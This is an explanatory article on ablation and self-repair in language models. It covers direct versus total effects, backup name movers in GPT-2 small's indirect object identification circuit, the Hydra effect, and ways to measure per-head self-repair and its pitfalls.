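# Correcting Ablation-Based Importance Estimates for Self-Repair in Language Models

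## What are ablation and self-repair?

Ablation is a way of finding out what one part of a neural network does. A researcher replaces that part's output with something uninformative, runs the network again and compares the new result with the old one. In language models, later parts of the network often behave differently when an earlier part is ablated, and the change tends to make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Because of it, ablation can make a part that contributes a great deal to an answer look unimportant.

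Ablation and self-repair are concepts from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained model's behaviour through the computations inside it. Research on self-repair studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and relies on the fact that their parts communicate by addition.

### The residual stream and the logits

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token's position. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 entries. It starts as an embedding, a learned encoding of the token and its place in the text. The model then applies a series of layers, each made up of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, while the MLP is a set of neurons that processes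 each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Researchers number both from zero, so "head 9.6" means head 6 in layer 9.

Most later work describes this architecture using the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, so the vector at any point is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. An attention layer's output is also a sum, with a separate term for each head, although programmers usually implement the heads as one large matrix multiplication. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later layer writes the opposite.

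Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the word "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream: an attention layer, a single head, an MLP layer or one neuron. For simplicity they count the embedding as a component too. If $c_i$ is what component $i$ writes at the last position, the final residual stream there is

$$r = \sum_i c_i .$$

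Two steps turn $r$ into a prediction. The first is normalisation, which divides the vector by a number proportional to its size. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give the formula for RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common versions, where the divisor for a vector with $d$ entries is

$$\sigma(r) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} r_j^2}.$$

LayerNorm, the version of normalisation used in GPT-2, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry. The second step is the unembedding, a matrix that converts the normalised vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

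Write $w_t$ for the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of token $t$, with the learned weights of the normalisation step folded in. Leaving aside a constant offset in some models, the logit is

$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{\sigma(r)} \sum_i c_i \cdot w_t .$$

Each component thus has its own share of the logit. Suppose $\sigma$ is 2 and three components write 6, 3 and −1 in the direction of the token "Mary". Their shares are 3, 1.5 and −0.5, so the logit is 4. Deleting the first component would leave a logit of 1 if nothing else changed. But $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, so deleting a component usually changes it. Later components also take the stream as input, so their outputs may change.

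### A test case: indirect object identification

Most of the detailed work on self-repair uses one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Outputting the name that appears only once solves all of them.

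The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts and gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, since the model also assigns probability to continuations such as "the" or "his".

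Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this metric to the alternatives. It isolates the choice between the two names, because a component that raises every name's logit equally cancels out in the subtraction. It also stays close to the sum above, because a component that adds one unit in favour of "Mary" does so whatever the other components do, apart from the effect of normalisation. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" might raise the probability of that name by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. However, the metric can rise only because the wrong answer's logit fell, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

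### Zero, mean and resample ablation

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output with something else, and the choice of replacement matters. One such component is head 9.9, which copies "Mary" to the last position on the prompt above.

Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, so head 9.9 adds nothing to the stream. It is the easiest kind to implement, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the head's usual output as a constant input, and removing it disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

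Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts, so head 9.9 writes a blend of many names and no longer favours "Mary". This removes information that varies across the reference set and keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that the next word is a name. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, because a name occurs twice in every IOI prompt and an average over IOI prompts would have preserved that information. They averaged within one sentence template at a time so that each position kept its grammatical role.

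Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produces on a different input. For example, head 9.9 writes "Alice" when its replacement output comes from a sentence about Alice. McGrath and colleagues consider this probably the most principled choice, since every replacement is an activation that occurs in the model. A single replacement is noisy, so they averaged the effects of 15 replacements for each prompt. The result differs from that of mean ablation, which averages the activations first and then runs the model once.

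### Noising and denoising

Resample ablation becomes more precise when the researcher chooses the second input to match the first. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two procedures that start from such a pair, a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt. The model shows the behaviour on the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt has the same form but lacks some feature of interest, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

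In noising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and saves the activations, then runs the clean prompt and overwrites one component's output with the saved one. For example, the researcher copies head 9.9's output from the Alice prompt into the run on the Mary prompt, and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls if the head was needed. Denoising does the reverse, copying the head's output from the Mary prompt into the run on the Alice prompt, and the logit difference rises if that output is enough to restore the answer.

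The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components such an experiment can find. Replacing all three names reveals every component that handles names or their repetition. If only the last name is changed, so that Mary does the giving, the same two names stay in the same places, so the experiment reveals only the components that track which of them is the indirect object.

Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising the head breaks the completion, but denoising the head alone does not restore it, because the corrupted prompt still has another word in place of "Peace". When either of two components is sufficient, denoising one restores the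 behavior, but noising one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda include backup heads, described below, in this second case.

### The heads of the IOI circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed one for IOI with 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. With the remaining heads mean-ablated, it reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. It is harder to establish that the circuit is also complete, because completeness concerns what happens when parts of the circuit itself are missing.

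The heads fall into seven classes. The last column describes what each class does on the Mary and John prompt. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token's position a large weight while collecting information.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it was |
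| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally, more once the name movers are gone |

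The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, here John. More generally, when a text contains A followed by B and then A again, induction heads raise the probability that B comes next. They depend on previous-token heads, which mark B as the token that came after A.

The evidence for the name movers is fairly direct. Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For the three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers passed the same test with the sign reversed. Later papers often call such heads copy-suppression heads.

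"Backup" is a looser label. Wang and colleagues counted a head as a backup if its effect was above 2% after the name movers were removed, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Eight heads met it, but only four behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours "John", and one writes negatively. Rushing and Nanda add that on more general text the backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation, so the label describes their role in this task rather than a fixed type of head.

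### The discovery of self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking that they had not missed any name movers. They expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they remeasured each head's direct contribution to the logits, the main contributors were now heads that had barely mattered before. The negative name movers also pushed less strongly against the right answer, and head 10.7 now pushed slightly towards it.

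Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report a similar result for the same three heads. Removing them lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57, a loss of 11%. This is about twice the percentage loss that Wang and colleagues found, but the two percentages are not strictly comparable because the starting values differ. Both losses are small, given that these heads contribute most to the answer.

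In July 2023 McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this happened outside one task in one small model. They ablated whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using prompts that called for factual recall, such as naming the sport that Honus Wagner played. In the examples they show, removing an important attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They also found that late MLP layers responded. These layers normally push down the logit of the model's favourite token, a form of erasure, in which a later component counteracts what an earlier one wrote. When the earlier layer was ablated, the MLPs had less to counteract and pushed the logit down less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored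 about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text, because whole layers are large components to remove and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. For many of their models, they used a million tokens from The Pile, a general training dataset. Self-repair appeared in several model families, mostly in the later layers, but it was irregular. For the same head, it could be nearly absent on one token and more than offset the original loss on the next.

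A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit, with every later component and the normalisation scale held at their original values. Self-repair is the part of that direct effect that changes later in the model make up for after the component is ablated. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

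How much a model restores seems to depend on its size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran the IOI task on six Pythia models trained on the same data and zero-ablated the heads that retrieve the right name. They compared the models at the point where the ablated heads directly contributed 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the logit difference rose by about 0.05, so the repair slightly exceeded the damage. In the largest, with 12 billion, it fell by 0.38, so the model restored only about a quarter of the loss. An ablation score from a small model may therefore need a much larger correction than the same score from a large one.

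## Why can ablation understate what a component contributes?

Ablating a component removes whatever it was adding to the answer's logit and also changes the input of every later component that reads the residual stream. If those later components raise the logit as a result, the measured drop is smaller than the ablated component's original contribution.

### Direct and total effect

McGrath and colleagues separate these two consequences with definitions from causal inference, which studies how forcing one variable to a new value changes another. Suppose a researcher makes component $i$ write $\tilde c_i$ in place of its usual output $c_i$, then reads the logit of token $t$. If everything after the component runs normally on the altered stream, the drop in the logit is the total effect:

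$$\mathrm{TE}_i = \ell_t - \ell_t\big(\mathrm{do}(c_i=\tilde c_i)\big).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ means that the researcher sets the value by hand instead of letting the model compute it. An ordinary ablation experiment measures the total effect. For the direct effect, the researcher makes the same replacement but also resets all the other components, written $M$, to the outputs $m$ they had in the original run:

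$$\mathrm{DE}_i = \ell_t - \ell_t\big(\mathrm{do}(c_i=\tilde c_i,\ M=m)\big).$$

McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a helpful component's effects are negative in their formulas and positive here.

If the normalisation scale also keeps its original value, every term in the logit except component $i$'s own cancels, leaving

$$\mathrm{DE}_i = \frac{(c_i-\tilde c_i)\cdot w_t}{\sigma(r)}.$$

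Under zero ablation, this is the component's share of the logit, so a researcher can compute it from the original run without ablating anything. Under resample ablation, the replacement may add a little to the logit of $t$, but McGrath and colleagues consider that amount negligible when the replacement prompts are well chosen.

The two effects differ by what the later components do. Let $c'_j$ be what a later component $j$ writes after the ablation. With the normalisation scale still fixed,

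$$\mathrm{TE}_i = \mathrm{DE}_i - \sum_{j\ \text{after}\ i}\frac{(c'_j-c_j)\cdot w_t}{\sigma(r)}.$$

The sum is the total change in the later components' own contributions to the logit. If it is positive, the later components have made up for part of the loss, so the total effect is smaller than the direct effect. If it is negative, they depended on the ablated component and now contribute less, so the total effect is larger. In a real model, the normalisation scale also changes, which adds another term.

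This comparison shows only the net change in later components. If one component's contribution falls by 0.5 because it relied on the ablated component, and another's rises by 0.5 because it takes over, the changes cancel and the two effects agree. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that nothing compensated.

### A worked example

Suppose a head H adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer. A later component, the eraser, writes −0.4 times whatever H wrote. Another later component, the backup, writes 0.3 when H is absent and nothing when H is present. A researcher zero-ablates H, and the normalisation scale stays at 1.

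| Source | H present | H ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head H | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Eraser | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Backup | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Ablating H lowers the logit by 0.3, so its ablation score is 0.3, although its direct effect is 1.0. Two changes account for the 0.7 difference. The eraser has nothing left to cancel, which restores 0.4 (released erasure), and the backup starts writing, which adds 0.3.

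Removing either cause from the example confirms the split. Without the backup, the logit would fall from 0.6 to 0, and ablation would give 0.6. Without the eraser, it would fall from 1.0 to 0.3, and ablation would give 0.7. The two amounts add up only because the eraser and the backup don't affect each other in this example, though real components may.

The eraser hides part of H's contribution only because it responds to H. If it wrote −0.4 on this prompt whatever H did, ablating H would take the logit from 0.6 to −0.1, a drop of 0.7, and only the backup would hide any of H's contribution. Rushing and Nanda therefore use the word erasure only where the earlier component causes the later one to oppose it. They don't use it for two components that push in opposite directions because both respond to a third.

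### Is released erasure really an understatement?

How far the ablation score of 0.3 understates H's contribution depends on how that contribution is measured. H writes 1.0, and by that measure the score is 0.7 too low. In the intact model, the eraser reduces this to a net contribution of 0.6, and by that measure the score is only 0.3 too low, all of it due to the backup.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy models. In both, a variable $x$ copies an input $u$, and the output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ stands for the rest of the network. In the erasure model, $f = -x$, so the output is always zero. In the self-repair model, $f$ is zero when $x = u$ and equals $u$ when $x$ is set to zero, so the output is always $u$. Setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged in both models, so the total effect is zero. Yet $x$ contributed nothing to the output in the erasure model,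 whereas it supplied the entire output in the self-repair model before the ablation.

So a low ablation score under erasure can fairly reflect the component's net contribution. McGrath and colleagues similarly argue that an attention layer's direct effect is a poor guide to its influence on the answer if a later layer is certain to undo part of what the attention layer writes. But a researcher who wants to know which head copies "Mary" to the last position needs the 1.0, because the head does copy the name and other components can read it before the eraser acts.

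Rushing and Nanda include both causes in self-repair and leave open what the "true effect" of a fully repaired component would be. It might be irrelevant, or it might be important but compensated for. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the original component or the ones that replace it are responsible for the answer. They suggest approaching this question with actual causality, a theory of which event caused an outcome. That theory faces the same difficulty, since a second cause may have been ready to produce the outcome anyway.

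Researchers also disagree about how common the two causes are. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) presents compensation as a fixed opposition that already operates in the intact model and that ablation merely releases. If that holds generally, most of the gap between direct and total effects is like the eraser's 0.4, and the ablation estimate is closer to the net contribution than the direct effect would suggest.

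Readers of ablation results need to be clear about which quantity a score measures. An ablation score of 0.3 measures exactly how the logit changes when H is removed and the rest of the model can respond. It is a poor measure of how much H writes, and whether it misstates H's net contribution depends on how much of the gap between the score and what H writes comes from backups.

### The name movers in the IOI task

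In the best-documented real case, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small together, and the logit difference fell by only about 5% (roughly 0.18).

Gong and colleagues account for the missing loss more fully. They used zero ablation and a single template, "When A and B went to the place, B gave an object to", with 96 prompts for each of four random seeds. For each group of heads, they summed the direct contributions to the logit difference before and after the ablation. In the table below, the row for everything else is the total minus the heads' contributions.

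| Source | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers have a joint direct effect of 2.52 but a joint total effect of 0.28, so ablating them measures about a ninth of their direct effect.

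The backups account for only about half of the compensation. Head 10.6, a typical backup, already attends to "Mary" in the intact model, but its contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after the ablation. The other half comes from the remaining 133 heads, whose combined contribution goes from negative to positive. These include the two negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues also saw weaken after the knockout, so some of the change is reduced erasure, but we can't tell how much from the combined contribution alone.

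An experiment in *Copy Suppression* (2023) links the negative heads' opposition to "Mary" more closely to the name movers. It left the name movers in place but replaced what the negative heads received from them with an activation from a prompt with three unrelated names. The negative heads normally attend more to "Mary", but after the edit they attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with an average difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Their opposition to "Mary" therefore depended on the name movers' output, as erasure requires.

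Backup heads seem to react to wider changes in the computation. Removing the output of the name movers, the heads that retrieve the right name, from the backup heads' input does not appear to be enough to activate them. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* compared full ablation of the name movers with a narrower cut, which removed their output only from the input of selected later heads. Under the narrow cut, copy-suppression heads increased their contribution to the right answer. Backup heads contributed more after full ablation, but under the narrow cut their contribution barely changed or fell slightly.

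Gong and colleagues calculated each column using the normalisation scale from its own run, so part of the rise in the later heads' contributions may come from rescaling rather than a change in the heads' outputs. Wang and colleagues also used a different kind of ablation and a wider set of templates, so we can infer little about the effect of either choice alone from the gap between a 5% loss and an 11% loss.

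### Direct and total effects across whole layers

McGrath and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of every attention and MLP layer in their 32-layer Chinchilla model on the logit of the model's top prediction. They used 1,209 factual prompts from Counterfact, a dataset built to test methods of editing facts in language models. They measured the direct effect with an unembedding-based score, which converts a layer's output straight into logits with the final normalisation scale fixed. Their ablation-based score measures the total effect as the drop in the same logit under resample ablation.

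On most prompts and in most layers, the unembedding-based score was larger than the ablation score, and the two correlated poorly everywhere except in the late layers. The researchers had expected the ablation score to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on its output.

To find out why, they summed the changes in all later layers' direct effects after each ablation. In the intermediate-to-late layers, this total compensation closely tracked the direct effect of the ablated attention layer. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. That figure describes the relationship between direct effect and compensation, not between direct and total effects.

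Even with a fit this close, the direct and total effects can diverge. Suppose the compensation averages 70% of a layer's direct effect, and the direct effect predicts 92% of the variation in compensation. The total effect is then 30% of the direct effect plus all of the unpredicted variation. Under these assumptions, the direct effect would predict only about 68% of the variation in the total effect, because compensation cancels most of the direct effect but none of the unpredicted variation.

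The measured compensation was incomplete on average at every attention layer past layer 13, so ablating these layers lowered the logit, but by much less than their direct effects implied. When early layers were ablated, later attention layers compensated more than the MLPs did. By layer 22 the MLPs' response was the better predictor of compensation, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLPs that normally push the top prediction down. Most of the gap between the direct effect and the ablation score at that depth therefore arises because these MLPs suppress the prediction less after the ablation, and the score may be close to the layer's net contribution. For earlier layers, where later attention layers take over, the ablation score is more likely to miss a contribution that did reach the output.

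These results are for whole layers, which contain many heads with different functions. A layer's scores can combine the effect of a head whose loss later components compensate for with the effect of a head those components depend on.

### Successor heads, where the two effects roughly agree

Compensation does not distort every comparison. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "14" into "15". They examined head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B on 128 512-token passages of ordinary text from The Pile.

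At each position, they measured how much ablating the head increased the loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. They then calculated what share of the head's benefit came from cases of succession. For the direct effect, they replaced the head's output only at the end of the model, so that no later component could respond. For the total effect, they replaced it where the head writes it. For the indirect effect, they gave later components the replacement but let the head's original output reach the logits.

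| Ablation | Direct | Total | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38.2% | 27% | 6.5% |
| Resample | 33% | 30% | 5.8% |

With resample ablation, the direct and total figures differ by only three percentage points. Succession accounts for a small share of the head's indirect effect, which suggests that the head performs this task mainly by writing the answer directly to the logits. In a separate test on 64 numbered-list prompts, it had the largest direct effect of any head on the correct next item in every prompt. Roughly half of the model's layers come after this head, so a lack of later components that could respond does not explain why the two figures are close.

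The contrast with the name movers is still weaker than it looks, because the percentages are shares of the head's total benefit and don't measure its size. If later components restored half of the head's contribution on every kind of text, the total benefit measured by ablation would halve, but succession's share would stay the same. The figures support the claim that ablation and direct measurement broadly agree about what this head is for, although the shares differ by 11 points with mean ablation. They do not establish that ablation correctly measures the size of the head's contribution.

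### Components with a large total effect and no direct effect

The direct effect can also understate a component's contribution. A component may write nothing towards the answer directly and still be indispensable, because later components need its output to find the answer.

Suppose the worked example also has a head G, which contributes nothing directly to the logit but provides a signal that both H and the backup depend on to locate the right name. With G present, the logit contribution is 0.6 as before. With G ablated, H and the backup write nothing, the eraser has nothing to oppose, and the contribution falls to 0. G therefore has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 0.6, compared with 1.0 and 0.3 for H. Ablation ranks G above H even though only H contributes directly to the logit.

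Similarly, in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that zero-ablating the S-inhibition heads lowered performance by 1.31 and zero-ablating the induction heads lowered it by 1.34, compared with 0.28 for the name movers. The induction heads write their output at the second "John", but the model's prediction is read from the last position. Only attention heads can move information between positions, so the induction heads' output has no direct effect on the answer. The S-inhibition heads do write at the last position, but they matter mainly because they direct the name movers' attention away from "John".

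Wang and colleagues showed how much the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads by replacing those heads' output with what they produce when Mary is the one giving the drink. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, and the name movers now attended to "John" and copied that name. This change is not comparable with an ablation score, because a false signal does more harm than a missing one. But it shows that heads that write little about the answer themselves can determine which answer the model gives.

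Ablating heads like these may also trigger compensation less often. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the backup name movers respond to the same signal as the name movers. If so, the signal remains when only the name movers are ablated, but ablating the heads that produce it would disable the backups too, as in the example with G. Rushing and Nanda also report informally that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to undergo self-repair.

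The early layers of McGrath and colleagues' model fit the same pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct effect. Measuring only direct effects would therefore miss much of the computation that leads up to an answer, and using only ablation can miss the later components that produce the answer directly.

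## How is self-repair measured for a single component?

Rushing and Nanda compare how much the logit changes when they ablate a head with how much it would change if nothing later in the model responded. For one head and one token,

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the value in the ablated run minus the value in the original run. This equals the drop in the head's direct effect minus the total effect. For the earlier head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For head H in the toy example, it is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7.

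The formula uses the change in the direct effect because a replacement output can also add to the logit. If the replacement in the first case added 0.1, the direct effect would fall by only 0.4, and self-repair would be 0.2. The replacement usually adds almost nothing, so Rushing and Nanda often treat the change as the negative of the original direct effect.

They use the logit of the token that actually comes next in the text, after subtracting the average logit across the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so without this step a uniform rise could look like repair. A logit difference doesn't need this correction.

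### What the sign means

For a head with a direct effect of 0.5, and a replacement that adds nothing, the possible results are as follows.

| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Complete repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |

Downstream breakage means that later components do worse without the head's output. Overcorrection means that changes in later components more than replace what the head contributed, so the model gives the right token a higher logit without the head than with it.

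The interpretation reverses for a head whose direct effect lowers the correct token's logit. If the direct effect is −0.5 and ablating the head raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Here the negative value indicates repair, because later changes have restored part of the head's negative effect. A self-repair value is therefore hard to interpret without the direct effect.

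A value of zero can also hide breakage and repair that cancel out.

### Which later components respond?

To find out where the repair comes from, Rushing and Nanda split the total into three terms:

$$\text{self-repair} = \sum_{h}\Delta\text{DE}_h + \sum_{m}\Delta\text{DE}_m + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{norm}}.$$

The first sum covers the attention heads after the ablated one, and the second covers the later MLP layers. Both use the normalisation scale from the original run. The final term is the total minus both sums, and it reflects the change in that scale. If the backup in the toy example is a head and the eraser is an MLP layer, the three terms are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.

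This split credits the component that writes to the logit, which may not be the one that started the repair. For example, if an ablation causes one head to send a stronger signal, and a later head responds by copying the right name, the split credits the whole increase to the later head.

Gupta and colleagues apply the same accounting to groups of heads, with a separate term for copy-suppression heads. In one experiment on the IOI task, they ablated enough retrieval heads in each Pythia model to remove about 0.8 logits of direct effect, then averaged the results over 2,000 new prompts. All values in the table are in logits.

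| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Copy-suppression heads | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Total repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The two smaller models look much the same by total repair, since both overcorrect, but the repair comes mainly from different heads. In the 410M model, most of it comes from copy-suppression heads that suppress the right name less. In the 1B model, other heads make up for more than the whole loss, and the copy-suppression heads add slightly to the loss.

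Each term is still a net sum. In the 12B model, the other heads together restored only 0.07 logits, yet the loss grew by 0.30 when Gupta and colleagues prevented selected backup heads from responding. The 0.07 may be the sum of larger changes that partly cancel, although the researchers have not tested this.

The MLP term can hide similar cancellation. Rushing and Nanda examined individual neurons in the last MLP layer of four models, ablating one earlier head in each. They estimate that about 60% of the neurons barely changed, most of the rest made small changes that mostly cancelled out, and a few had a much larger effect. In Llama-7B, where the layer has 11,008 neurons, the strongest self-repairing neuron alone made up for at least a tenth of head 30.8's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens tested.

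The neurons that repair most strongly also vary from token to token. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten strongest repairing neurons on each of the tokens with the most self-repair. No neuron was among the ten on more than 16% of those tokens. Averaging over tokens would therefore understate how concentrated the repair is on a single token.

### Results for single heads on ordinary text

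Rushing and Nanda tested models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families, as well as Llama-7B, on The Pile. They resample-ablated one head at a time and applied the formula to each token.

Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so an average over all the text would mostly reflect tokens where the head does little. For their main comparison, Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2% of tokens (20,000 out of a million) on which each head's direct effect was largest. The results therefore describe what happens when a head strongly promotes the correct token. They provide little evidence about its ordinary behaviour, or about cases where it suppresses the correct token.

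Even some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. In that model, the attention heads and the MLP in each layer run in parallel on the same input, so only the final normalisation can respond to a change in a last-layer head.

Repair was usually incomplete, so ablating these heads still lowered the logit by a small but noticeable amount. Heads in the same layer also differed widely in how much was repaired. Rushing and Nanda conclude that the data don't fit any simple rule, such as later components restoring 70% of every late head's direct effect.

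Self-repair varied even more across individual tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 looked repaired on average, but the amount differed greatly from one token to the next. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the direct effect had no clear relationship with the change in the logit.

The lack of a relationship is unsurprising for a head with little direct effect, but head 20.14 has large direct effects on some tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later changes may repair it almost completely. Complete repair would produce this pattern, but so could large downstream changes unrelated to the head's direct effect. Because Rushing and Nanda chose the four heads by hand, the plots show that such heads exist but not how common they are.

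Rushing and Nanda had thought that ablating single heads might give cleaner results than McGrath and colleagues' whole-layer ablations. The variation persisted, so ablation size alone does not explain it.

Repair may appear concentrated in late layers partly because the method measures only the repair of direct effects. An early head that mainly supplies information to later heads has little direct effect to repair, even if another head could supply the same information. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* says that earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers because converting a component's output directly into logits becomes less reliable further from the end of the model.

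Newer models may also behave differently. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and the reversal grew when the previous layer wrote more. The paper did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Phi and did not test Pythia.

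Ablating a head in one of the newer models might therefore reduce erasure more than it does in GPT-2, which would raise measured self-repair. But Patrawala and colleagues compared whole output vectors, which may differ mostly in directions that have little effect on the right token's logit. The reversal was also strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, before the late layers where Rushing and Nanda found most repair. Rushing and Nanda's results for older models may not carry over to newer ones, but the direction and size of any difference are uncertain.

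### Why percentages are unreliable

Self-repair can be expressed as a percentage of the direct effect to compare heads that contribute different amounts. For example, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3 has 60% self-repair. The percentage is unreliable when the direct effect is close to zero, as it is for most heads on most tokens. The table gives invented values for one head on three tokens.

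| Token | Direct effect | Self-repair | Self-repair ÷ direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000% |

The average percentage is 363%, although the head is less than fully repaired on the two tokens where its direct effect is larger. Token C inflates the average because the head's direct effect on it is tiny.

Rushing and Nanda met this problem when they calculated what percentage of each head's direct effect the normalisation change restored. The unadjusted averages were too extreme to interpret, so they kept only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100%. The result was about 30% in many layers, which they treat as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

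Both adjustments affect the average. In the table, filtering out token C gives 45%, whereas keeping it and clipping its percentage to 100% gives 63%. Filtering also changes what the average measures, from how much repair a head receives in general to how much it receives when it contributes most.

Another problem with clipping is that it discards breakage and limits overcorrection. Discarding breakage can make random variation around zero look like repair. If half of a head's tokens show 50% repair and the other half show −50%, the true average is zero, but clipping turns the negative values into zeros and raises the average to 25%.

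A clipped average also doesn't show how repair is distributed across tokens. An average of 30% could mean that every token is 30% repaired, or that 30% of tokens are fully repaired and the rest not at all. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their figure could partly reflect the second case, because on many tokens the effect of normalisation exceeded the head's direct effect.

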